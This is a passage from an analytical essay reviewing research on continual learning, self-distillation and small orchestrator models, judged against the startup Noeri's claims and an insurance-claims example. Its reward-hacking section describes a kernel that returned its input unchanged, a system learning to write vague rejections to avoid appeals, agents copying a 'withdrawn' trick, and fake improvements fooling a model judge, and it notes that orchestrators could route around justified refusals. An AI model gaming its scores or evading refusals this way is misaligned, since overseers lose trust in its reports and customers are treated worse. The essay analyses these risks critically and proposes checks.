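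Suppose a single parameter *w* controls whether the model predicts "pipe" or "tyre" after "burst", and the probability of "pipe" is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ʷ). The parameter starts at 0, so the probability is 0.5. A homeowner's letter then contains the phrase "burst pipe". The penalty is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and its gradient is −0.5. With a learning rate of 1, *w* rises to 0.5 and the probability of "pipe" to 0.62. If the phrase appears again in the letter, *w* rises to 0.88 and the probability to 0.71.

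Sun, Li and colleagues used this idea in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) to process long texts with less computation. Guestrin co-wrote the paper, but Choi did not. Most language models are transformers, which keep a record of every earlier token and look through all of it to predict the next one. Their recall is excellent, but each token takes more computation than the one before. A recurrent network instead compresses everything so far into a summary of fixed size, which keeps the computation per token constant but leaves out a lot.

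Sun and colleagues replaced the summary with a small model and trained it on each token as it arrived. The small model had to reconstruct the token from partial information:

ℓ(*W*; *xₜ*) = ‖*f*(*x̃ₜ*; *W*) − *xₜ*‖²

Here *x̃ₜ* is an incomplete version of the token's embedding, and *f* is the small model's attempt to restore it.

They tested networks with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The new networks' predictions kept improving as they processed more text, as transformers' predictions do, while those of Mamba, a popular recurrent network, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens. The drawback was speed, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one, which makes it hard to run many steps at once. To reduce this problem, the researchers processed tokens in batches of 16, but the more powerful of the two versions still spent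 a lot of time moving data in and out of memory.

Taking notes on a long input can count as a kind of learning. Sun and colleagues proved that a simple version of their method gives exactly the same output as linear attention, a known substitute for a transformer's record that needs less computation. With a different kind of learner, the method reproduces the transformer's own attention mechanism. A customer would care more about how long the effect lasts. The method resets the changing parameters for each new text, so the model would lose whatever it picked up from one homeowner's letter before reading the next.

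### Cartoons and long documents

Both founders co-wrote *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (Dalal, Koceja and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to cartoons. The team took a model with 5 billion parameters that could make three-second clips, added test-time training layers, and fine-tuned it on about seven hours of *Tom and Jerry* from the 1940s. The model could then turn a written storyboard into a one-minute cartoon without any editing. A video that long takes more than 300,000 tokens. Generating it with a full transformer would have taken 11 times as long as making 20 separate three-second clips, while test-time training took 2.5 times as long.

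Viewers compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had made them. Test-time training scored 34 Elo points above the next best method, equivalent to winning about 55% of the comparisons. That lead is small given how much computation the method needs. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, took only 1.8 times as long as the separate clips, and it had beaten test-time training by 28 points on 18-second videos. The fine-tuning took the equivalent of 50 hours on 256 Nvidia H100 chips, and the videos still had obvious faults, such as a piece of cheese that hung in mid-air.

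Tandon and colleagues, again including both founders, returned to text and used a simpler design. Their model is an ordinary transformer, except that it can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step on predicting those tokens, as in the burst-pipe example. The step changes some of the parameters in the last quarter of the model's layers. Earlier tokens can influence the model only through those changes.

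Learning while reading works poorly if the model's original training prepared it to stay fixed, so Tandon and colleagues included the process in the training. For each training text, the program had the model learn as it read, measured the penalty along the way, and then adjusted the model's starting parameters to reduce it. In a small experiment, a model prepared this way did almost as well as a full transformer, while one without the preparation did only slightly better than a model that could see only the previous token.

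The largest models they tested had 3 billion parameters. Given 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the new model predicted text slightly better than a full transformer and processed the input 2.7 times as fast. But training it on texts of 8,000 tokens took 3.4 times as long, and most training uses short texts like these.

The new model was also very bad at recalling details. When the researchers hid a number in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, the full transformer found it 86% of the time and the new model 5%. An insurer might use such a model to follow the general course of a long dispute, but would still need an ordinary search to find the policy number. This suggests that continual learning, too, should store patterns that hold for many claims in the parameters and facts about one customer in notes.

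### Training on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026), which both founders co-wrote, is about problems where one excellent answer is enough. For example, a model might try to write a faster kernel and train on the scores of its attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average score because the model will have to do the task repeatedly. Here only the best attempt counts, and the model doesn't need to be useful afterwards.

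The system makes 512 attempts at each of 50 steps, or 25,600 in all. It keeps a record of earlier solutions and starts new attempts from some of them, mostly ones with high scores but also some that it has rarely tried. The training gives each attempt a weight:

weight = exp(β*R*) ÷ average of exp(β*R*)

*R* is the attempt's score, and β sets how strongly the training favours the best attempts. Training makes attempts with a weight above 1 more likely and those with a weight below 1 less likely. Suppose three attempts from the same starting point score 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares each score with the average, so it encourages the 3, discourages the 1 and leaves the 2 alone. With β at 2, the weights are 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60, so the training discourages both the 1 and the 2 and concentrates on the 3.

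The table compares some of the results with the best that people or AI had achieved by then.

| Problem | Better if | Previous best | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (mathematics) | Lower | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (mathematics) | Lower | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (mathematics) | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
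| Kernel for protein models, A100 chip (microseconds) | Lower | 4,531 | 2,198 |
| Same kernel, H100 chip (microseconds) | Lower | 1,371 | 1,161 |
| Kernel for DeepSeek's models, AMD chip (microseconds) | Lower | 1,654 | 1,669 |
| Programming contest on fishing nets (points) | Higher | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (biology) | Higher | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a run cost about $500. Many earlier AI records had required closed frontier models. Even Qwen3-8B, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 1.50525 on the first inequality, slightly better than the 1.50530 that Google's AlphaEvolve first achieved with Gemini models. This supports premise 1, though the small model needed thousands of attempts, each of them scored.

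Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested how much each part of the method contributed to the H100 kernel. When the model made 25,600 separate attempts without training, its best kernel took 5,352 microseconds. Starting from earlier solutions, still without training, cut this to 2,061. That was slower than the best human entry, but adding training brought the time down to 1,203, which was faster. Training without the earlier solutions barely helped, giving 5,274. Most of the gain therefore came from a saved record of good attempts, which is much safer to keep than a retrained model.

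Spending $500 makes sense for a new molecule, or for a kernel that will run on thousands of chips, but not for a single insurance claim. The method also needs scores that show gradual progress, so it doesn't yet work on problems where an answer simply passes or fails. Nobody uses the model afterwards, so the experiment doesn't address forgetting.

### The model as its own teacher

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can learn from pass-or-fail problems and produces a model for further use. Guestrin co-authored this paper without Choi, but it has the closer link to Noeri's staff. Krause, Thomas Kleine Buening and Hübotter, who led the project, are all on the founding team. Yu Sun, who worked on all four test-time training papers and came up with the long-document method, is not on the team's published list.

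The method lets a model learn from comments as well as scores:

1. The model attempts a problem, such as writing a short program.
2. It receives feedback in words, for instance that the program divided by zero on line 73.
3. The same model, now with the feedback in its input, goes back over the attempt and computes new probabilities for each token. If another attempt at the problem succeeded, the model sees that too.
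4. The training program shifts the model's ordinary probabilities, the ones it gives without feedback, towards the new ones.

The model with feedback is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. The loss, or total penalty, is

loss = Σₜ KL(*pₜ* ‖ *qₜ*), where KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*(*i*) × log(*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*))

*pₜ* and *qₜ* are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the token at position *t*. The outer sum covers the tokens of the attempt, and the inner sum covers every possible token at each position. The training step treats *qₜ* as fixed, so the student moves towards the teacher and not the other way round.

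In one example, the researchers asked for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the model wrote it correctly. The feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher disagreed only with the small part of the code that sets where the list ends. If the student gives that part a 90% chance and the teacher gives it 20%, with only one alternative, it adds about 1.15 to the loss. Tokens on which they agree add nothing.

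Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot single out a mistake like this. Hübotter and colleagues compared their method with an improved version of GRPO, a common technique that gives each attempt one score and applies it equally to every token. With GRPO, the model learns nothing when every attempt fails.

GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 41.2% on 131 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Self-distillation raised it to 48.8% and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The researchers scored the model on the same problems it had practised on, although it had trained with only half of the tests for each one. The comparison between the two methods is fair, but neither score shows how well the model would do on new problems.

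The researchers did use new questions to test science and the choice of software tools. Those tasks had no written feedback, so the teacher saw successful attempts instead. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B, in per cent, after up to five hours of training on four chips:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.2 | 74.5 | 80.9 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
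| Biology | 30.8 | 59.9 | 56.8 |
| Materials science | 58.9 | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| Choosing tools | 57.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |

Self-distillation did better on everything except biology, though often only slightly. Its answers also averaged less than a third the length of GRPO's, which would make the trained model cheaper to run.

Another experiment compares updating a model's parameters with keeping notes in its input. The researchers chose nine very hard coding problems and allowed about 2,750 attempts at each. Self-distillation found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts by the unchanged model and 35.6% for a model that kept a running record of feedback in its input. The record outgrew the input limit after about 1,000 attempts, so the oldest feedback dropped out. The result suggests that a model can retain lessons in its parameters that no longer fit in its notes,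 but nine problems are too few for a firm conclusion, and an insurer's notes would rarely get that long.

### Forgetting

The update rule explains why catastrophic forgetting happens. In the earlier example, two mentions of a burst pipe raised the probability of "pipe" to 0.71. Suppose the changes carried over from one letter to the next, and the next three letters were about burst tyres. The same rule would lower the probability of "pipe" to 0.31, which is lower than it was before the model had learned anything. A real model can distinguish motor claims from home claims by the other words in the letter, but it still uses many of the same parameters for both.

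Hübotter and colleagues checked for forgetting by giving their model four unrelated tests after training it on code. Its score for following format instructions fell from 83.9 to 83.2, and its score for broad knowledge rose from 62.5 to 62.9. Its scores fell from 14.0 to 12.3 on hard everyday requests and from 13.7 to 11.1 on creative writing. The average fell by 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 for GRPO and 2.1 for a model fine-tuned on the teacher's answers.

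The researchers conclude that methods in which a model learns from its own attempts "do not suffer from catastrophic forgetting". That is a reasonable description of the average result after one round of training, although the model lost about a fifth of its creative-writing score. Earlier work had suggested the same, including *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which Danqi Chen of Noeri's founding team co-wrote. A likely reason is that the model's own attempts are already probable under its parameters, so learning from them requires smaller changes.

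Premise 3 depends on many rounds of training. If each of twelve monthly updates caused a further loss of 1.1 points, the total loss over a year would be about 13 points. The losses might instead level off, but one round of training on one task is not enough to tell.

Some of this forgetting would be harmless, since a claims model doesn't need to write stories. But the insurer would have a problem if the model got worse at flood claims after a dry summer without any. Mixing old flood claims into each update should help. The insurer could also leave part of the model unchanged. Tandon and colleagues added a fixed layer next to each layer that changes, as "safe" storage for the model's existing knowledge. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a small add-on called a LoRA and left the original parameters untouched. Noeri lists "lightweight updates" among its research topics. An insurer could remove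 such an add-on to restore its old model, but the add-on could still damage old skills while in use.

### Wrong and missing feedback

Code suits this kind of learning unusually well because the computer reports errors accurately and within seconds. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if the feedback is misleading or uninformative. Detailed feedback could even make a mistake more harmful than a single wrong score would, because it gives the model much more to copy. If a claims handler wrongly writes that the flood exclusion applies, the teacher may accept this and "correct" the student's sound reasoning at every step that depends on it.

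The kind of feedback also matters. In one comparison on the coding problems, the model scored 39.9% when it learned only from error messages and test results, 42.6% when it learned only from its own successful solutions, and 48.3% when it learned from both. An insurer would therefore benefit from collecting examples of good decisions as well as complaints about bad ones.

Small models benefit less from self-distillation, because the model is its own teacher and has to be capable enough to use the feedback. Self-distillation clearly beat GRPO on the larger Qwen3 models but only slightly on the smaller ones, and it did worse than GRPO on an older Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Premises 1 and 3 are therefore in some tension, since the cheapest models to run may be the worst at learning after deployment. Combining self-distillation with GRPO helped the smallest Qwen3 model. A company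 could also use a larger model as the teacher, which is ordinary distillation, but it would then depend on that larger model again.

Missing feedback is harder to deal with, because it can look like success. If the model wrongly rejects a claim and the homeowner appeals, the insurer learns of the mistake. If the homeowner gives up, the insurer sees only an undisputed rejection. A system that treated silence as approval would learn to reject more claims like that one, and would most likely make mistakes with customers who rarely complain. To find these mistakes, the insurer would have to pay someone to review a random sample of undisputed decisions.

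### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is more dangerous in a system that keeps learning, because training makes a trick that earns a high score more common. In a fixed model, a trick such as GPT-5.5's kernel that returned its input unchanged stays an isolated fault until someone finds it. The weighting that Yuksekgonul and colleagues use would be especially vulnerable, because it favours the highest scores most strongly, and a high score caused by an error in the scoring program can look just like a breakthrough.

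Their results show that the risk depends heavily on the problem. In mathematics, the system produces a function that anyone can check, so a high score is hard to fake. For the kernels, the contest organisers confirmed that the winning code followed the rules, but warned that its lower numerical precision could cause trouble in full-scale use. In biology, the system added steps that directly improved the benchmark's own measure, though this was not cheating. The researchers also required acceptable results on a second measure and tested the result on data not used in training. Eric Sun of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who reviewed the work, still cautioned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights.

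Insurance is further from mathematics than any of these. Suppose the insurer scores its system by the share of rejections that nobody appeals. If vague letters lead to fewer appeals than clear ones, the system might learn to write vague letters. Its score would keep improving while customers were unintentionally treated worse.

The insurer could guard against this with a measure the system never trains on, such as an experienced handler's verdict on 100 random claims a month. If the training score rises but the handler's verdicts don't improve, someone should stop the updates and find out why.

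### Months of real use

None of these five papers follows a system through months of real use. The science experiments compare results after up to five hours of training, the work on single problems stops after 50 steps, and the long-document model starts afresh with each text. Noeri promises a self-improvement loop "running in production", but its homepage gives no results from customers. The research makes it plausible that a model can learn from its work for a while without much damage, but it doesn't show whether a model can do so for two years.

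An insurer could test this at modest cost by running three copies of its claims model. It would leave one copy unchanged, give another up-to-date notes, and let the third keep learning. Each month it would test all three on the same new claims and on a fixed set of old ones, and staff would decide the right answers. The unchanged copy would show how much the work itself had changed. If the copy with notes did as well as the one that kept learning, the insurer would have no reason to take on the risks of retraining.

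## Small models that direct larger ones

A company can also leave a large model unchanged and train a small one to use it well. The founders' project with Stanford's microbiology and immunology team took this approach and gave them part of the idea for Noeri. Choi told Bloomberg that she and Guestrin developed a small model that learned to use OpenAI's older models. In Wheatley's account, they fine-tuned it until, to their surprise, it did better on the team's projects than the more advanced GPT-5.

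The founders have therefore tied this line of research to the company. But there is no known paper on the project, and neither Wheatley nor Dina gives the task, how performance was measured or the margin over GPT-5. The task could have been sorting abstracts by topic or planning experiments, and beating GPT-5 at planning experiments would be a much greater feat. In Stanford Report's *Agentic AI in biomedical research* (2026), the Stanford data scientist James Zou describes some agents that work like research assistants and others that come up with an idea, analyse the data and write the paper mostly by themselves. It also matters whether GPT-5 had the same tools, since being able to search the team's own files would give a model an advantage.

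A similar result from another group makes the story more plausible. Researchers at Harvard Medical School, Oxford and the Broad Institute used reinforcement learning to train a model, ATHENA-R1, to answer questions about medicines by using 212 biomedical tools, such as drug databases and interaction checkers. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, it beat GPT-5 by a wide margin on open-ended questions, although GPT-5 had the same tools. It also beat a model about 80 times its size.

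Guestrin and Choi have co-written papers on how such systems can learn. The earliest of them changes no parameters at all.

### Criticism in place of gradients

To train a neural network, a program works backwards from the final penalty, layer by layer, to calculate how each parameter contributed to it. That calculation is impossible for a written instruction, which has no parameters. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) kept the backward pass but replaced the numbers with written criticism. Guestrin and Zou were co-authors, and *Nature* published the work in 2025.

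Suppose an insurer's instruction reads "Decide whether the policy covers this damage." A homeowner writes that a pipe burst in March, but the policy ended in February.

1. The model reads the instruction and the letter, and answers that the policy covers burst pipes.
2. A second call to a model evaluates the answer and finds it wrong, because the policy had ended.
3. A third call turns this into advice on the answer, which should have compared the date of the damage with the dates of the policy.
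4. A fourth call sees the instruction, the answer and that advice. It concludes that the instruction should mention dates.
5. A fifth call rewrites the instruction as "First check that the policy was in force when the damage happened. Then decide whether it covers the damage."

Steps 4 and 5 can be written as

criticism of instruction = LLM(instruction, answer, criticism of answer)

new instruction = LLM(instruction, criticism of instruction)

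where LLM(...) is a request to a language model that contains the items in brackets. In a longer chain of models and tools, the criticism travels back one link at a time, at a cost of at most one extra call per link. If two later steps use the same output, that output collects criticism from both. The program can also pool the criticism from several letters before it rewrites the instruction, so that the new wording doesn't suit only one of them.

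TextGrad raised accuracy on a counting task from 77.8% to 91.9% by rewriting the model's instruction. The new instruction was to list each item with its quantity before adding up the quantities. TextGrad can also improve a single answer instead of an instruction, and it raised GPT-4o's score on a set of difficult science questions from 51% to 55%. On hard programming problems, GPT-4o solved 23% at the first attempt, 31% with the best earlier method and 36% with TextGrad.

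A criticism is a model's opinion and may be wrong, whereas a real gradient is calculated from the penalty. If the fourth call had wrongly identified the word "damage" as the problem, the fifth would have fixed the wrong thing. *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds a check in which a model splits the reasoning into steps, writes several versions of each and takes a majority vote. This raised one score from 68.2% to 70.4% and required an average of 5.9 extra calls.

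TextGrad is good evidence that software can tune instructions, which is half of premise 2. It offers little support for the words "even by a small model", because Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume the critic is one of the best models available.

### A planner that learns inside the running system

AgentFlow trains a small model to do the planning. Pan Lu, now on Noeri's founding team, led the work with Zou, and Choi was a co-author. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, divided the system into four modules, each a copy of the same open-weight model with 7 billion parameters:

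- The planner chooses the next small goal and a tool for it, such as a web search or a program that runs code.
- The executor runs the tool.
- The verifier decides whether the result is valid and whether the system now knows enough to answer.
- The generator writes the final answer.

All four share a written record of what has happened so far. The first three take turns until the verifier's check passes or the system reaches its turn limit. Only the planner is trained.

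A system may make ten decisions before it gives an answer, and only the answer can be marked right or wrong. Li and colleagues therefore let the whole system attempt each question eight times and gave every decision in an attempt the same reward, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

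If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every decision in the two successful attempts gets about +1.73, and every decision in the other six gets about −0.58. Training makes decisions with a positive number more likely. A pointless search in a successful attempt also gets credit, but over thousands of attempts, useful decisions appear more often among the successes.

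These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Kind of test | The 7B model alone | GPT-4o | AgentFlow before training | AgentFlow after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need searching (four tests) | 15.5 | 49.1 | 47.2 | 57.3 |
| Assistant tasks with many steps (one test) | 3.2 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 33.1 |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 29.1 | 35.1 | 31.7 | 51.5 |
| Science and medicine (two tests) | 50.0 | 45.5 | 56.5 | 63.5 |

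GPT-4o, a 2024 model, apparently had to answer without tools, which put it at a serious disadvantage on questions that need searching. Comparing AgentFlow before and after training is fairer, because both versions had the same tools and modules. Training the planner added 7 to 20 points.

The researchers also tried other planners on six of the tests. Using GPT-4o as the planner raised the average score by 5.8 points, while training the small planner inside the running system raised it by 17.2. Fine-tuning the small planner to imitate GPT-4o's plans lowered the average by 19 points, even though distillation worked well for commonsense inferences and maths answers. GPT-4o's plans only show how to respond to situations that GPT-4o encountered. The small model makes different mistakes, and it can't learn from the copied plans how to recover from them.

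The trained planner also learned which tool suits which job. On medical questions, the share of its calls that went to Google fell from 66.2% to 10.9%, while the share that went to Wikipedia search rose from zero to 59.8%. Noeri wants to automate choices like these, which are part of an expert's craft. The planner, a model with 7 billion parameters, learned them without anyone writing them down, but its training required thousands of questions with known answers and another language model to grade its work.

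### An orchestrator that watches the bill

AgentFlow's planner directs tools and copies of itself. The closest published work to the microbiology project, from Nvidia, trained a small model to direct much larger ones. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to decide, at each step of a task, whether to search the web, run code, or call another model. The other models included GPT-5 and models specialised in code and maths. Choi was a co-author, as was Ximing Lu of Noeri's founding team.

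Models make this choice badly without training for it. GPT-5 mostly called the cheaper GPT-5-mini, which hurts accuracy. The untrained Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, which saves little money.

The researchers' reward takes account of correctness, cost, speed and the user's wishes:

reward = Σ *pᵢ* × *mᵢ* if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

Each *m* is one measurement of an attempt, such as its cost, its running time or how often it called a particular tool. The program rescales each measurement to a range of 0 to 1 across the attempts at the same task, with 1 for the cheapest or fastest. Each *p* is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the user cares about that measurement.

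Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1 and cost a weight of 0.5, and ignores everything else. One attempt gets the right answer for $0.40, another gets it for $0.10, and a third gets it wrong for $0.05. On the cost scale they score 0, 0.86 and 1. Their rewards are 1, 1.43 and 0, so training favours the cheaper right answer, and the wrong answer gets no credit for its low cost. If all three had been right, their rewards would differ only by cost.

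An insurer that wanted to keep customers' letters on its own computers could give a high weight to a local search tool. On test questions with preferences like this, the trained model followed the preferences better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 did.

Su and colleagues needed thousands of practice tasks whose results a program could check. They had language models generate the tasks, along with the databases and tools each one required, in ten fields. During training they kept changing the available tools and their prices, so that the model would learn to weigh up the tools it had instead of memorising one routine.

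The table gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), FRAMES and τ²-Bench. HLE is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, FRAMES tests fact-finding, and τ²-Bench tests the use of software functions. Cost and time are averages per question on HLE and FRAMES. The basic tools were search, code and functions for particular fields.

| Model in charge | What it could call | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Minutes |
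|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B | Basic tools and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The trained model, Orchestrator-8B, beat GPT-5 on all three tests for less than a third of the cost. The lead is narrow, and on τ²-Bench it may come from the test set-up. OpenAI reported 84.2 for GPT-5 there, higher than Orchestrator-8B's score, but the researchers could only reproduce 77.7.

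The two rows for the untrained Qwen3-8B show that access to larger models raised its HLE score from 4.7 to 30.6. Training then added only 6.5 points while cutting the cost by two-thirds. Most of the ability came from the models it called, and training mainly taught it when not to call them. The trained model beat GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, but it used GPT-5 for about 40% of its steps. These results support premise 2 much more than premise 1. They also don't support premise 5, because a customer who owns the orchestrator still depends on whoever owns the models it directs.

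An orchestrator can move to a different set of models without retraining, and it will be about as good as they are. When Su and colleagues replaced the models Orchestrator-8B directed with others it had not seen in training, it again had the best scores and the lowest cost of the seven models they tested as orchestrators. But the new set did not include GPT-5, and Orchestrator-8B's HLE score fell to 22.0.

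### What passing a task up really costs

A simple calculation shows the appeal of the arrangement and its weak point. Suppose a call to a frontier model costs $0.50 and a call to a small model $0.02. The small model looks at every claim and passes up the hardest 20%. The average cost per claim is

0.02 + 0.20 × 0.50 = $0.12

which is 38 cents less than sending every claim to the frontier model. If the insurer spends $50,000 on examples, training and testing, it breaks even after about 132,000 claims. With the 21 cents per question that Orchestrator-8B saved, it would take about 240,000.

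Routing mistakes can erase this saving. Sending an easy claim to the frontier model wastes 50 cents, which is tolerable, but keeping a hard one can cost far more. Suppose the small model makes mistakes on 1% of the claims it keeps, and the frontier model would have got those claims right. That is 0.8% of all claims. If each mistake costs $50 in appeals and staff time, the average claim costs 40 cents more, which cancels the entire saving.

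So the small model has to identify the claims it can't handle correctly, which may be harder than handling the claims. A model that has never learned how flood exclusions work may not detect that a claim depends on one. The insurer could measure how often this happens by also sending the frontier model a random sample of the claims the small model kept, and having staff review those where the two models' answers differ.

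The break-even point also depends on the price of frontier models. If the price of a call fell to $0.10, the saving would shrink to 6 cents and the insurer would need more than 830,000 claims to break even.

### Against the models of late 2026

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are poor guides to what a customer could buy today. The blog post *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026) reports scores on GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 problems in genomics and related fields that each require a long chain of decisions. GPT-5.5 solved 12% of them, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 28.7%. A specialist model trained for six months to beat the older model could have ended up well behind the newer one. OpenAI is also specialising. Its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) presents a model for life-sciences research that eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use since September.

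The best current evidence comes from Noeri itself. A week after its launch, the company published *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), which compares its system with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on eight tests. The system starts with an open-weight model, usually DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and improves the training data, the model, and the instructions and tools around it. The table shows Noeri's highest score on each test and the higher of the two closed models' best scores, in per cent.

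| Test | Noeri | Cost per task | Best closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 66.0 | $0.13 | 55.4 (Opus) | $0.52 |
| Enterprise operations | 50.4 | $0.02 | 35.8 (Opus) | $0.39 |
| Legal work | 40.5 | $0.92 | 18.5 (Opus) | $6.40 |
| Workflow automation | 67.8 | $0.49 | 56.0 (Opus) | $0.35 |
| Healthcare | 66.1 | $0.024 | 61.0 (GPT) | $0.012 |
| Drug discovery | 75.7 | $0.30 | 75.8 (GPT) | $0.42 |
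| Biology research | 80.0 | $0.08 | 81.4 (GPT) | $0.13 |
| Medical records | 79.9 | $0.02 | 79.9 (Opus) | $0.15 |

Noeri is clearly ahead on the first four, probably ahead on healthcare, and level on the rest. It was also cheaper on six of the eight, sometimes by a wide margin. On medical records, a cheaper version of its system came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 for about a thirtieth of the cost. These results support premise 1 much more strongly than the microbiology story does, because the scores, the costs and the rival models are public.

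However, the lead disappears in drug discovery and biology research, the tests closest to the project that gave the founders the idea. Noeri chose the two closed models because most teams use them. They are not the strongest on sale, and Noeri's charts leave out GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable.

Part of the gain came from starting with a good model. On the finance and law test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone scored 48.7%, while GPT-6.2 Sol scored 40.2% and cost more. Noeri's system raised Flash's score to 57.4% at about the same cost per task, and to 66.0% at seven times the cost. A customer should weigh Noeri's price against the improvement over 48.7%, which it could get almost for free by using Flash alone.

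A specialised model does the job itself in these results, so they also don't test a small model that directs larger ones. The two approaches save money in different ways. Noeri changes the data, the model and the surrounding software together, so the headline scores don't isolate the effect of better instructions and tools.

An orchestrator may also be useful when a model refuses to answer, because it can turn to another one. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), an expert graded models' reports on how the chemical saponin breaks open human cells in a patient's sample so that a laboratory can study the microbes. DeepSeek's V4 Pro earned 85% and cost $0.05, while Claude Opus 5 earned 75% and cost $2.15. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The grades mean little because there was only one question and one judge, but the refusal shows why switching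 models would be convenient for a hospital laboratory. It is also worrying in general, because the same system would route around justified refusals.

### Can a small model do the tuning?

Three papers from 2026 are relevant to premise 2 and use newer models. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Moon (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and improves the notes and files it receives at the start of each round. Within a round, an orchestrator has specialised agents try several approaches, and a verifier scores them. On the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, every model that had room to improve scored higher this way than in its own supplier's coding agent. Six problems is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the software around a model is worth tuning even when the model is excellent.

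The other two papers use smaller models. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Tang (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B design teams of copies of itself, judge how well each team did, and then train on the teams' work. After two rounds, it performed 1.2 to 1.6 times better per token it wrote on open-ended tasks that no program could grade.

Kong (2026), in *Local-First RSI*, used even smaller models and ran everything on an Apple computer. A model with 8 billion parameters rewrote an instruction for condensing text, a model with 4 billion followed it, and a fixed program decided whether the new wording was better. In every run that accepted at least two changes, the score rose from 0.65 to between 1.6 and the maximum of 2.0. Each accepted change took about 21 minutes. The model rewriting the instruction needed to see the exact text of past failures, and summaries of earlier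 rounds added nothing measurable.

Premise 2 therefore holds up well where a program can check the result, even with very small models. AgentFlow and ToolOrchestra also support it, making it the best supported of the premises this research touches. An insurer's decisions are harder to check, and without a reliable check the small model has no reliable feedback to learn from.

### When more agents make things worse

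Noeri tells customers that their AIs will "team up on your hardest problems", but a June 2026 Stanford HAI article, *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, describes research in which two models working together did worse than one alone.

In the founders' own papers, working with other models sometimes lowered scores. GPT-5 scored 35.1 on HLE with basic tools but 21.2 when it could also delegate to other models. AgentFlow's four untrained modules solved a number puzzle 31% of the time, compared with 33% for the single model and 24% for AutoGen, a rival team of agents. At each handover, a model can lose information or trust a wrong answer. Training raised AgentFlow's score on the puzzle to 53%, so the problem seems to be untrained cooperation more than the use of teams.

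Reward hacking might also spread from one agent to another, because every module in a system like AgentFlow reads the same record. If one agent closes difficult claims by marking them "withdrawn", the others may see this in the record and copy it.

Adding another model as a judge may not catch such tricks. Kong planted 11 fake improvements, written to fool a grader, among the proposed instructions. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted eight of them and never chose the one genuine improvement. The fixed program accepted none of the fakes and chose the genuine one every time, because it only compared the output with what the output should have contained. For insurance claims, the nearest equivalent is the set of held-back old cases, as long as none of the agents can read or change it.

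## Plurality: many right answers and many AIs

Many questions have no answer that a program like Kong's could check, because sensible people give different answers and more than one of them is acceptable. Choi has worked on questions like these for years, and the word "plural" has travelled from that research into Noeri's name. It can refer to at least three claims:

- Plural answers: a question may have several acceptable answers.
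- Varied models: AI models should differ from one another.
- Many owners: many people and organisations should own the AI they use.

These senses of plurality are easy to confuse. Noeri's homepage lists pluralistic alignment, which is about many right answers, as a stage in Choi's career, and explains the company's name as "a pluralistic ecosystem of gifted minds", which is about many AIs.

None of these claims implies the next. There may be three good answers to whether an elderly father should move in with his daughter's family, but one model could be used to explain all three, so plural answers don't require varied models. Varied models don't require many owners either, since Google could build a thousand and rent them all out. The reverse inferences also fail. For example, a thousand insurers could each own a copy of the same model.

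### Delphi

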